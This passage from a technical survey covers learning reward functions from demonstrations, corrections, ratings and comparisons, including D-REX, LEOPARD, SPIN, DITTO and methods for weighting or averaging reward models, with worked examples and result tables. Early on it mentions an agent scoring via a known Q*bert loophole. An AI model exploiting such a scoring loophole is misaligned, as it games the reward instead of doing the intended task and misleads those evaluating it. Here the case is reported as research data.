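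Random behaviour is more useful in graded amounts. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrations and then replaces a growing share of its actions with random ones. It ranks the resulting trajectories higher the less noise they contain. A feature that becomes more common as the noise increases is probably bad, and one that is equally common at every noise level probably doesn't matter.

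Agents trained on D-REX's rewards beat the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated robot tasks and video games, based on their best run out of three. One of those wins came from a known loophole in Q*bert that gives almost unlimited points. The exception was Pong, where the agent averaged −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

Another option is to pair the demonstration with the agent's own attempts. As the agent improves, the two trajectories become more alike and the reward model learns finer distinctions from the pairs. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) shows that adversarial imitation is a special case of this method. In adversarial imitation, the reward model learns to score the expert above the current agent while the agent tries to close the gap in scores. Language-model developers do the same when they treat a human-written answer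 as preferred over the model's own.

The worse examples can come from the current policy alone or from all earlier policies as well. Sikchi and colleagues tested both options on a simulated hopping robot. When the expert began hopping backwards partway through training, the learner that used only the current policy adapted faster, because the other had to unlearn its old rankings. When they made the robot 20% heavier, the learner that also used earlier policies adapted faster.

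Pairs that automatically rank a demonstration above the agent's own attempt become misleading once the agent matches or overtakes the demonstrator. Ibarz and colleagues took their automatic pairs only from the start of training, which limits this risk.

The robot learns the details of a movement from pairs that set the human's trajectory against a slightly changed version of it. But small variations on route X all stay in the square, so from these pairs the robot could learn to drive smoothly across it, but not whether to take the side streets instead.

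### Mehta and Losey's unified method

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, use such small changes to teach robot arms. Starting from a human trajectory ξ, their method generates alternatives

ξ̂ = ξ + M · λ

Here λ is random noise, and M is a matrix that spreads the noise over neighbouring time steps so that the path bends smoothly.

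The reward model learns to score each demonstration above its alternatives. It also learns to score a corrected segment above the robot's original segment and above small variations on the correction. People's comparisons enter the loss unchanged. The method adds the losses for the three feedback types, and the designer weights each type by choosing how many pairs it contributes.

The method trains three neural networks on the same feedback and averages their rewards. If the networks rank two trajectories differently, the robot can ask the person which is better. To turn the reward into motion, an optimiser searches for the path with the highest reward. If the goal is known, it searches between a fixed start and that goal. Reinforcement learning would instead require trial and error, which can be slow or unsafe with a person next to the arm.

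In the user study, 15 people each taught a seven-jointed robot arm one of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the person, or scooping and pouring. Each person gave six pieces of feedback to each of four methods. The unified method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. Two imitation methods received six demonstrations each, and Ibarz and colleagues' Atari method received two demonstrations and four comparisons.

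On the task of keeping away from the person, the unified method had significantly lower regret than all three rivals. On the other two tasks, it significantly beat the Atari method and one of the imitation methods, but not behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrations. Participants rated it the best learner. They also preferred it for future use over the same two rivals, but not over behavioural cloning. They did not find it significantly easier to teach. Speed may have affected their preferences, since the unified method and behavioural cloning took about 10 minutes and the others took more than 15.

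Only five people taught each task, and the methods differed in how they learned and planned as well as in the feedback they received. A simulation with 15 artificial users better isolates the effect of mixing feedback types. The unified method had significantly lower regret with six pieces of feedback split across all three types than with six pieces of any one or two types. Part of the benefit may come from timing, because the robot retrained between corrections but received all its demonstrations before its first update.

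Mehta and Losey also compared their unified method with DemPref. Across 500 simulated users, DemPref had lower regret when its feature list contained all three relevant features. When one was missing, DemPref got worse with more comparisons, because it attributed the answers to the two features on its list. The unified method, which had no feature list, did better in that case.

### LEOPARD

LEOPARD compares demonstrations with everything the agent has tried instead of with nearby alternatives. Brown and colleagues argue that using only nearby alternatives discards the information that a demonstration is better than most other behaviour.

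LEOPARD turns each piece of feedback into an ordering of trajectories. For each trajectory in an ordering, it uses the Boltzmann rule to calculate the probability that a person would choose that trajectory over everything ranked below it. When only one trajectory is ranked below it, this is the usual formula for a comparison.

Each comparison forms its own ordering, so contradictory answers can't create a cycle within an ordering. The demonstrations form a single ordering, with failed attempts at the bottom, the agent's trajectories in the middle and good demonstrations at the top. For example, if the robot has tried Y and Z, and the owner has demonstrated a good trip X and a failed trip F, the learner models a choice of X from all four trips, a choice of Y over F and a choice of Z over F. If someone has also ranked the demonstrations within a group, the ordering includes that ranking too.

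LEOPARD's loss is the negative logarithm of the product of these probabilities, plus a penalty for abrupt changes in reward from one step to the next. The reward model trains until the loss levels off, the agent trains on the new reward, and the cycle repeats with new comparisons. Each pair that the reward model puts in the wrong order adds at least log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss, so if the total loss is below that, every pair is in the right order.

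Brown and colleagues considered a simpler likelihood, in which a person chooses the demonstrations as a group over the agent's trajectories. A reward model could fit that choice by scoring one demonstration very high and another below the agent's current behaviour. The agent could then get stuck if it had to pass through the low-scoring behaviour to reach the high-scoring one.

In all four simulated environments, LEOPARD beat both the staged method and Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences (AILP), the older method that trains on both feedback types at once. With demonstrations and comparisons, AILP's best average scores across five training settings were 25 in Half Cheetah, −172 in Cliff Walking, −684 in Lunar Lander and 150 in Ant, all well below LEOPARD's. However, LEOPARD also received demonstration rankings, which AILP can't use, and the Cliff Walking averages leave out runs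 with extremely low scores, including two of LEOPARD's 16.

Brown and colleagues then tested whether mixing feedback types works better than using more of one type. They first found how much of a single type LEOPARD needed to do moderately well, then divided that amount between types. For instance, a mix of comparisons and demonstrations had half as many of each as when that type was used alone. The table shows average final rewards, with standard errors.

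| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
| Good and failed demonstrations | 2,870 ± 609 | 883 ± 79 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |
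| All three | 3,640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1,580 ± 296 |

Comparisons and good demonstrations together scored higher than comparisons alone in every environment, though the gap in Lunar Lander was small. The mix scored higher than good demonstrations alone in two environments and lower in two, and most of these gaps are within the noise. The mix is a safe choice when it isn't clear which type suits a task, but the results don't show that mixing types works better than collecting more good demonstrations.

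Replacing some of the good demonstrations with failed ones lowered the score sharply in Half Cheetah and Ant. The failed demonstrations came from agents trained to minimise the true reward, so they were much worse than most honest mistakes. A person's near miss might teach the learner more, but it could also be better than the agent's early behaviour, which would make LEOPARD's ordering wrong.

### What the pairs leave out

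Ratings lose the most information when converted into comparisons. Trips rated 9 and 8 produce the same preference as trips rated 9 and 2, so the size of the difference is lost. Trips rated 3 and 2 also produce a preference for the first, with no indication that both are bad. Two equal ratings produce no strict preference.

Conversion therefore gives all the feedback a weakness of comparisons, which record which clip is better but not by how much. Ibarz and colleagues point out that clips worth 10 and 11 points produce the same label as clips worth 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if its training data includes pairs that link these clips through intermediate values. In the game Seaquest, the comparisons did not convey how much more bringing rescued divers to the surface was worth than shooting enemies.

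Converting a demonstration into comparisons loses the fact that the person made a single choice from a set. If the learner models a demonstration of X as one choice from three routes, the odds of A over B are multiplied by 7.4. Converting it into the pairs "X over Y" and "X over Z" multiplies them by e³, or about 20, because the learner then treats one choice as two independent ones. LEOPARD avoids this double counting by modelling one choice from the set. But its set contains only trajectories already observed, so it still leaves out routes that the owner rejected and the robot never tried.

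### One demonstration against 20 comparisons

The double counting gets worse as the number of pairs grows. Suppose the owner demonstrates X once, then chooses Z over X in 20 comparisons. The robot pairs the demonstration with 100 of its own trips along Z, so it has 100 pairs that favour X and 20 that favour Z. The fitted reward model predicts that the owner would choose X 83% of the time, although 20 of the owner's 21 choices favoured Z.

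Giving the generated pairs less weight changes the result:

| Weight of each generated pair | Total weight for X and for Z | Predicted chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 and 20 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 20 and 20 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 1 and 20 | 5% |

At a weight of 0.01, the demonstration counts as much as one comparison. Some designers may want it to count for more, since it can contain more information, but they should choose that weight deliberately rather than let the number of generated trips determine it. If the alternatives were small variations on X, they would contradict the comparisons less directly but still make up most of the training data.

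Sikchi and colleagues set the balance with an explicit weight α:

loss = α · loss(expert over agent) + (1 − α) · loss(other rankings)

With this loss and rankings of just 10 other trajectories, their simulated robots learned to open a door and turn a pen in one hand. Earlier methods that also used the expert's states but not its actions failed at both tasks, even with more expert data. In theory, the extra rankings can shrink the gap between the expert's reward and the agent's, which weakens the guarantee that the agent will perform close to the expert. The researchers did not see this harm final performance.

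LEOPARD adjusts the weight of each source according to how much data it contains, and ties the weight of the agent's plentiful trajectories to that of another source, such as the demonstrations. Modelling a single choice from a set, instead of many separate pairs, also limits the effect of having many trajectories. Choosing X from a set with 100 trips along Z multiplies the odds of A over B by only about 51, while 100 separate pairs would multiply them by e²⁰⁰. The 20 real comparisons divide the odds by e⁴⁰, so they would outweigh the single choice but not the 100 pairs.

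### The case for conversion

Defenders of conversion value its simplicity. Brown and colleagues point out that their method needs only trajectories the learner has already seen, which avoids the Boltzmann rule's impractical sum over all possible behaviour. Conversion also turns every feedback type into evidence about differences in reward, so the designer doesn't have to reconcile separate scales or model how people set rating thresholds.

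This reply is convincing when the feedback is already comparative, as with rankings and most corrections, or when a good demonstrator's behaviour is paired with clearly worse behaviour. It is weaker for ratings, because a separate likelihood would preserve the size of the differences between them.

Conversion also fails when people make consistent mistakes. Mehta and Losey describe someone who can't reach the far side of a table, so all their demonstrations stop short of the goal. Every pair generated from these demonstrations marks stopping short as better, and generating more pairs strengthens the error. The same person could still correctly compare two movements that reach the far side. Mehta and Losey suggest that a robot could use such differences to identify which feedback types are biased, but it would then need a model of how people produce each type, and conversion was meant to avoid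 needing one.

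## Human-written answers treated as preferred over a language model's own samples

A developer can turn human-written answers into comparisons by pairing each one with the language model's own answer to the same prompt and labeling the human's answer as better. These pairs can then train a reward model or the policy directly.

Supervised fine-tuning, or plain imitation, makes each human answer more probable but gives the model no example of a worse one. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, compare two answers to a question about how people commute in Southampton. The reference answer admits to having no current data, while the model's answer invents percentages. Imitation makes the admission more likely. Training on the pair also makes the invented percentages less likely, which corrects a mistake the model actually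 makes.

### The SPIN loss

Chen and colleagues call their method self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN. It trains the policy without a separate reward model, using a step from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method for learning from ordinary comparisons. Suppose a policy maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy p_ref. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The best policy p then satisfies

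r(x, y) = λ · log(p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

where x is the prompt and y the answer. The constant cancels when both answers respond to the same prompt, so the policy's own probabilities can stand in for a reward model. SPIN puts this reward into the usual comparison loss:

loss = −log σ(λ · log(p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)) − λ · log(p(y′ | x) / p_ref(y′ | x)))

Here y is the human's answer, y′ is a sample from p_ref, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). After each round of training, the new policy becomes p_ref and generates the samples for the next round.

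### Where the learning stops

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and humans write answer a 70% of the time and answer b 30% of the time. If the model writes each answer half of the time, the human writes a and the model writes b in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of pairs. The reverse happens in 15%. In the remaining 50%, both write the same answer, so the pair provides no training signal.

| Model's chance of writing a | Pairs favouring a | Pairs favouring b |
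|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 15% |
| 60% | 28% | 18% |
| 70% | 21% | 21% |
| 80% | 14% | 24% |

At 70% the two kinds of pair balance and learning stops. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds in general for a model that can represent the human distribution: once the policy matches it, the loss gives no reason to change. They also derive the size of each step when training fully minimises the loss:

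new p ∝ p_ref · (p_human / p_ref)^(1/λ)

With λ = 1, the model in the example goes from 50% to 70% in one round. With λ = 2, it reaches 60% after one round and 65% after two. With λ = 0.5, it overshoots to 84%, returns to 50% and repeats the cycle. Chen and colleagues note that raising λ near the end makes training more stable.

None of this depends on whether a is better than b. The model would still end at 70% if humans wrote a out of habit and readers preferred b.

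The labels can also understate a real preference. If the writers choose *a* 70% of the time and follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, *a* is worth 0.85 points more than *b*. The reward learned from the pairs has the same gap when the model writes *a* 50% of the time, but no gap when the model writes it 70% of the time, because the learned reward measures what humans write more often than the current model does. A policy that maximised a reward with the original gap would always write *a*, and would do better than the humans if *a* really is better. SPIN instead learns to write *b* as often as they do. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers limits how well the model can perform.

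With unlimited data, SPIN and plain imitation have the same optimum, so any advantage for SPIN must come from what the model learns from limited data. Chen and colleagues tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters that had already imitated 200,000 dialogues. Using 50,000 of the same prompts, SPIN raised the model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds, while two more passes of imitation raised it by no more than about one point. The first round of SPIN added 2.7 points, the second 1.3 and the later ones less. By the second round, the model outscored one trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4.

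However, the "human" answers in this experiment came from OpenAI's models. The gains show that a weaker model can learn from a stronger one in this way, but they are poor evidence about learning from human writers.

### The same pairs from inverse reinforcement learning

SPIN's labels look like an assumption that someone added to the demonstrations. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, show that the same contrast follows from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. They set up an optimisation with two levels:

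- The upper level chooses the reward function r that makes the human answers most probable under the policy π_r.
- The lower level defines π_r as the policy that maximises r minus λ times its KL divergence from a reference policy.

The lower level has the solution

log π_r(y | x) = r(x, y) / λ + log p_ref(y | x) − log Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. To increase the likelihood of a human answer, the learner has to follow the gradient

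(1/λ) · (∇r(human answer) − average of ∇r over the model's own answers)

The second term comes from Z(x). The probability of the human answer depends on its own score and on the scores of everything else the model might write. The learner therefore has to raise the human answer's score and lower the others, even though nobody has labelled the model's answers as worse.

This formulation can also limit overfitting. Suppose the reference policy gives three possible answers equal probability, and the data contain only the third. Imitation moves all the probability to that answer. If rewards can range only from 0 to 2 and λ = 1, the two-level method gives it 79% and leaves the rest for the other two.

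*Getting More Juice* also treats SPIN as a special case in which the model generates its answers only once per round. Generating them more often made little difference. A 7-billion-parameter model that started with an average of 59.5 on six benchmarks reached 61.02 after two rounds of SPIN and 61.03 under the best setting with more frequent generation.

A separate reward model may help more. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) alternates between training a reward model to score demonstrations above the policy's current answers and training the policy on that reward. The table compares this method with SPIN after two rounds. MT-Bench is a test of conversation scored out of 10, and RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

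| | Average of six benchmarks | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.0% | 5.4 | 55.9% |
| SPIN | 59.8% | 3.3 | 38.9% |
| Separate reward model | 62.8% | 6.6 | 69.8% |

SPIN did well on MT-Bench after one round, scoring 6.2, but collapsed in the second. Chen and colleagues saw steady gains over four rounds from a different starting model, so the method may be sensitive to its settings. The new reward model's accuracy on safety questions fell from 62% to 49%, about the level of guessing, a drop that is not visible in its average.

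The two-level method has the same ceiling as SPIN if the reward model is flexible enough, because its upper level still maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues also trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 10,000 summaries written by a model with 6.9 billion. GPT-4 preferred the smaller model's summaries to the larger one's 24% of the time after imitation and 33% after the full method, so the smaller model got closer to the larger one but did not overtake it.

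### Adding real comparisons

Real comparisons can move the optimum away from the human distribution. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, fit both feedback types with one reward function:

objective = w · (fit to demonstrations) + (fit to comparisons)

In one version, the first term uses SPIN's pairs of human answers and model samples, and the second uses pairs that people or other models have judged. Another version uses plain imitation for the first term and DPO for the second.

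The paper compares the joint method with the standard sequence of imitation followed by training on comparisons. Suppose 70 of 100 demonstrations give answer a and the other 30 give answer b, but b wins nine of ten comparisons with a. With a penalty weight of 1, the standard sequence adds the two reward estimates. The log-odds of a over b are 0.85 from the demonstrations and −2.20 from the comparisons, so the model writes a only 21% of the time. The joint method instead uses the joint likelihood, treating every observation as a choice between a and b at β = 1. This pools the observations, so the model writes a (70 + 1) / (100 + 10) = 65% of the time.

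Pooling stops ten comparisons from overturning a hundred demonstrations. This helps if the ten comparisons are a noisy sample, but not if the writers chose *a* out of habit and the comparisons show what readers want. In that case, the designer would need a smaller *w*, to give the demonstrations less weight.

In experiments with models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, a separate reward model scored the joint method higher than the standard sequence. At 7 billion parameters, all three versions of the method beat a model trained in stages. In the smaller experiments, the "demonstrations" were answers written by language models and marked as preferred in a comparison dataset.

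### DITTO and learning from a handful of examples

SPIN uses tens of thousands of demonstrations. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method for adapting a model to one person's writing style from fewer than ten. DITTO briefly trains the model to imitate the demonstrations, then ranks them above the current model's samples, which it ranks above samples from earlier versions of the model.

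In each training batch, 70% of the pairs contain a demonstration and a current sample, 20% a demonstration and an older sample, and 10% a newer and an older sample. In the last group, the newer sample counts as preferred, on the assumption that each version of the model is better than the one before. That assumption did not always hold, because performance dipped slightly in the second round before improving.

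Unlike SPIN, DITTO keeps the reference policy fixed. In the example with answers a and b, suppose the reference stays at 50%, the penalty weight is 1 and all pairs use fresh samples. Learning would then stop at 60% instead of 70%, which makes the model less likely to copy the accidents of a few examples. Shaikh and colleagues tested the main design choices by measuring how often each version won against other methods:

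| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full DITTO | 70.1% |
| No pairs of newer and older samples | 68.1% |
| No pairs of demonstrations and older samples | 63.6% |
| All samples generated at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference policy updated each round | 45.8% |

The main benchmark used seven texts from each of 20 authors. GPT-4 judged which of two generated texts was closer to the author's real writing. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons on average, compared with 65% for imitation and 57% for SPIN. The aim was only to match the demonstrator, so being limited to the demonstrator's level did no harm.

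The researchers also ran a study with 16 people, who each supplied four emails and then compared generated emails without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 69% of the time and imitation won 56%. GPT-4 won 52% when it received the same emails as examples and 47% when participants wrote their own instructions for it. In a direct test, learning from demonstrations with DITTO took about a tenth as much data from each person as learning from comparisons.

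Many of these emails were closer to corrections than demonstrations. Participants could start from a draft by GPT-4, and they often changed nearly half of it. DITTO then paired the edited email with new samples instead of with the draft the person had improved.

Shaikh and colleagues give a condition under which DITTO would outperform its demonstrators. But the condition is a rearrangement of the claim that the model earns more reward than the demonstrators, so it doesn't help predict when this will happen. Shaikh and colleagues also assume that the demonstrators already maximise the reward, which would leave no room for improvement.

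### Is the human answer really better?

If readers would prefer the model's answer in 60% of pairs, then 60% of the labels are wrong, and training still moves the model towards the human answers.

Some evidence suggests that trained models can beat their reference answers. In *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to the references about 60% of the time. In the summary experiment by Zeng and colleagues, however, the references usually won.

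Neither result shows how often people prefer model text to human text, because language models wrote the references in both experiments and GPT-4 did the judging. Shaikh and colleagues warn that GPT-4 tends to favour text that resembles its own. People may also judge text differently from how they write it, so even if raters preferred model text, that would not prove that the writers had failed to write what they intended.

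A model can have a 60% win rate against human answers even if the demonstrations limit how good its answers can be. If humans sometimes write a and sometimes b, and a is better, a model that learns to write a almost every time wins whenever the human wrote b and otherwise ties. Xiao and colleagues designed their objective to make the model concentrate on the most common good answers like this. They argue that plain imitation instead spreads probability over everything in the data, including rare and poor answers.

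Developers can also filter the demonstrations. In one experiment, *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* used a reward model to select the 10,000 highest-scoring answers from a set of 160,000. A model trained to prefer these answers over its own samples beat one that only imitated them. However, the same reward model graded the results, so the test could not reveal errors in that model's scores.

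### Learning style instead of quality

Even when the human answer is better, the model may learn the wrong difference. Suppose 90% of human answers and 85% of the model's are correct, while 40% of human answers and 10% of the model's end with "Cheers". If the two features are independent, the reward that best separates the two groups adds

log((0.9 / 0.85) / (0.1 / 0.15)) = 0.46

for being correct and

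log((0.4 / 0.1) / (0.6 / 0.9)) = 1.79

for ending with "Cheers". The sign-off is worth almost four times as much as the right answer, simply because it is better evidence that a human wrote the text.

Differences in style between human-written answers and a model's samples are useful for DITTO but are a problem when style is irrelevant to the task. GPT-4's emails contained more stock phrases, such as "hope this message finds you well", than DITTO's did, and a person who wants emails in their own style would want those phrases removed.

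*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, July 2026) addresses this problem for agents that use software tools by comparing single actions instead of complete answers. At each step of an expert's trajectory, the current model proposes four actions without carrying them out. The method discards any that it can't interpret. It also discards any that are equivalent to the expert's action, such as the same tool call with its arguments in a different order, to avoid penalising an action that is just as good but looks different. It then pairs the expert's action with the remaining one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

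The remaining pairs can still differ in format as well as in the decision. Chen and Yuille therefore present each pair in several formats, changing the names of tools or the layout of the call but not the choice between actions. They also train on plain imitation throughout, so that the expert's action doesn't lose probability. The table shows success rates for a 2-billion-parameter model on a tool-use test and a 9-billion-parameter model on simulated customer service for a shop.

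| Training | Tool use, 2 billion | Customer service, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 57.1% | 21.7% |
| Imitation with varied formats | 83.4% | 23.8% |
| Agentic-DPO | 90.9% | 41.4% |

Most of the gain came from varying the formats on tool use, and from contrasting the expert's actions with the model's own in customer service. Without the varied formats, the smaller model partly learned the format instead of how to make the decision. It still scored 88.0% on the standard tool-use test, but when the researchers changed details such as tool names, it scored only 76.6%, compared with 85.5% for the full method.

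In customer service, reinforcement learning with full practice conversations did about as well, at 40.0%. It took 13.6 times as long per training step as imitation, while Agentic-DPO took 1.6 times as long. But Agentic-DPO learns only in situations the expert encountered, so it can't teach the model to recover from situations its own mistakes create later in a task.

### When the worse answer dominates the loss

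The comparison loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so the model can widen that gap by making the sampled answer much less likely, even if the human answer also becomes less likely. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model with SPIN, the probability of the demonstrations fell.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, analyse why this happens. In their example, the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 40% and the rejected one 10%. The table compares two possible training results, with a penalty weight of 1. The last column uses their proposed remedy.

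| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | DPO loss | Bounded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Result 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Result 2 | 20% | 1% | 79% | 0.18 | 0.74 |

The DPO loss is lower for the second result, even though that result halves the probability of the preferred answer and moves most of the probability to answers that nobody has judged. Probability couldn't move to unjudged answers in the earlier example, because a and b were the only possible answers.

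The bounded loss replaces the probability of the rejected answer with an average of its current and reference probabilities. With equal weights, that average cannot fall below half of the reference value, so suppressing the rejected answer further does little to reduce the loss. Cho and colleagues prove that the preferred answer keeps at least half of its original probability when there is a single pair and the loss falls steadily.

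The paper compares this remedy with two earlier ones. One adds an imitation loss on the preferred answer. At common settings, this loss has at least ten times as much influence on the preferred answer as the comparison loss does, and it can pull the model far from the reference policy. The other, DPOP, adds a penalty if the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy. The penalty discourages that drop but may do little to make the preferred answer more likely.

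| Method | Following instructions, 0.5 billion | Following instructions, 7 billion | School maths, 0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with imitation loss | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded loss | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

The differences are small, and each score comes from one training run. The pairs come from ordinary comparison datasets, so the experiment doesn't directly test the bounded loss on human answers paired with a model's own samples.

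Xiao and colleagues did test their remedy on demonstrations paired with the model's own samples. It classifies each answer separately instead of comparing the two. Leaving out an adjustable offset, the loss is

loss = −log σ(f(y)) − log(1 − σ(f(y′)))

where f is λ times the log-ratio of the current policy's probability to the reference policy's. The first term falls only if the demonstration itself becomes more likely, whatever happens to the sample. In training, the probability of the demonstrations rose instead of falling. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 31.8% on school maths and 36.6% on programming, compared with 28.6% and 31.7% for SPIN. The remedy doesn't remove the ceiling, because without the offset this loss also stops changing the model once it matches the distribution of the demonstrations.

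## Separate losses, averaged models and a shared posterior

A learner that converts all its feedback into comparisons loses information, such as the size of the gap between two ratings. It can avoid this by keeping each feedback type in its own form. Designers do this in three main ways:

- They train one reward model on a weighted sum of losses, with one loss for each feedback type.
- They train a separate reward model on each feedback type and average the predictions.
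- They keep one posterior over reward functions and give each feedback type its own likelihood.

### Weighting the losses

For comparisons, demonstrations and ratings, the weighted sum is

loss = w_C · L_C + w_D · L_D + w_R · L_R

The designer sets the weights, which is hard because the losses have different units. Suppose L_C is the usual negative log-probability and L_R is the squared error in predicting a rating. A comparison adds 0.69 if the model scores both trajectories equally, while a predicted rating that is off by three points adds 9. If the designer replaces a scale of 1 to 10 with one of 10 to 100, the same error adds 900, although the feedback contains no new information.

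A weight can also be read as an assumption about noise. If ratings follow a bell curve around the true return with standard deviation s, the negative log-likelihood of a rating is its squared error divided by 2s², plus a constant. A weight of 0.5 on the squared error therefore implies s = 1, and a weight of 0.005 implies s = 10. Leaving the weight out sets it to 1, which implies that s is about 0.7.

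Li and colleagues fit one reward function to demonstrations and comparisons, and tried different weights for the demonstration loss when training a language model with 7 billion parameters. Training on comparisons alone with DPO gave an average of 63.2% on six benchmarks. Adding the demonstration loss raised this to 64.3% in the main results, but only to 63.5% with a weight of 0.01. That setting lost most of the gain, although the researchers call the improvement robust to the choice of weight.

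They also tested the joint objective on three simulated robots, with 10,000 expert demonstrations and 20,000 comparisons of poor to middling behaviour. It clearly outperformed the standard approach of imitating first and then learning from comparisons, in which the comparison stage failed to improve on the imitated policy.

Designers can also weight individual pieces of feedback. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) multiplied the loss for each comparison by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much better annotators found the preferred answer. This raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 91.5% to 92.7%. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights reward model training data because comparisons are noisy and come from diverse sources, and reports that this works on real human preferences.

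### The scale problem in averaging

Averaging separate reward models still weights them implicitly, because a model whose scores cover a wider range has more influence on the average.

Suppose the delivery robot's owner always prefers route X to Y and Y to Z in comparisons. A reward model that gives the routes 2, 1 and 0 ranks them correctly, and so does one that gives them 20, 10 and 0. Error-free comparisons don't determine the range of the rewards, which in practice depends on details such as how long training lasts. The owner's ratings rank the routes in the opposite order, and a model trained on them gives X, Y and Z rewards of 0, 3 and 6.

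| Route | Narrow comparison model | Wide comparison model | Rating model | Average of narrow and rating | Average of wide and rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The two comparison models produce the same rankings, but the robot takes route Z with the narrow model and route X with the wide one.

Gaps of this size occur in practice. Wang and colleagues' rating model typically gave scores between 0 and 4, while their best comparison model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65, a range about nine times as wide.

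The usual remedy is to standardise each model's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. *DARC* (2026) does this separately for each prompt when combining several language reward models. In the example, both comparison models would then give the routes 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The rating model would give the same scores in reverse order, so all three routes would tie.

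Standardising gives every model equal influence, even if one learned from three ratings and another from a thousand comparisons. It also removes the strength of a preference, since scores of 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 become identical to scores of 0, 3 and 6. Subtracting the mean from every step's reward can also change the best behaviour in tasks where trajectories differ in length.

The alternatives have other drawbacks. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) notes that averaging ranks discards the size of differences, and that rescaling each model's scores to a 0–1 range is sensitive to outliers. If one trip ends in a crash that scores −100, the differences between ordinary trips almost vanish. Standardising with a mean and standard deviation computed in advance may fail when the model is applied to a different kind of data.

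### Averaging six types of simulated feedback

Metz and colleagues tested averaging with six feedback types. They used ten simulated environments: six with robots that run, walk, hop or swim, one with a robot arm and three with cars. A program produced the feedback from the true reward and policies already trained on it.

| Feedback type | How the program produced it | How the reward model learned from it |
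|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Sorted returns into ten bands of equal width | Squared error |
| Comparisons | Chose the clip with the higher return, leaving out near-ties | Bradley-Terry |
| Corrections | Restarted an expert policy from the start of a clip and kept the result if it was better | Bradley-Terry, against the original clip |
| Demonstrations | Used the expert's clips on their own | Bradley-Terry, against random behaviour |
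| Descriptions | Averaged the true reward over a cluster of similar states and actions | Squared error |
| Descriptive preferences | Chose the better of two clusters | Bradley-Terry |

Each type had 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 clusters. The clips came from policies at 20 stages of training, so they included both bad and good behaviour.

Used alone, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally led to the best policies, although demonstrations did best with the swimming robot. Other feedback types matched or beat comparisons in every group of tasks. Descriptions did well partly because they were simulated. Each one gives the learner the average true reward for a small region of the environment, and a person could hardly supply 10,000 such averages.

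The researchers then standardised the six models' predictions with a running mean and standard deviation and combined them in two ways. One was a plain average. The other gave less weight to uncertain models:

combined reward = Σ (μᵢ / σᵢ) / Σ (1 / σᵢ)

Each reward model contained four overlapping sub-models. For one step, μᵢ is the mean of their predictions and σᵢ is the standard deviation. Suppose one reward model predicts 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and another predicts −1 with a standard deviation of 2. The plain average is 0, while the weighted average is 0.6.

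In HalfCheetah, where a robot runs, the combined reward matched the best single feedback type and did much better than the average single type. In Walker2d, where a two-legged robot walks, it did no better than the average single type and sometimes did worse. Weighting by uncertainty did not solve the problem, and Metz and colleagues suggest that the uncertainties may have been poorly calibrated. Sub-models trained on the same misleading feedback can also give the same wrong answer, which then gets a high weight.

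Weights that vary from step to step can introduce another error. Potential shaping is harmless in a plain average, because the average of two potentials is itself a potential. When the weights change, the gains and losses from shaping no longer cancel over a trip.

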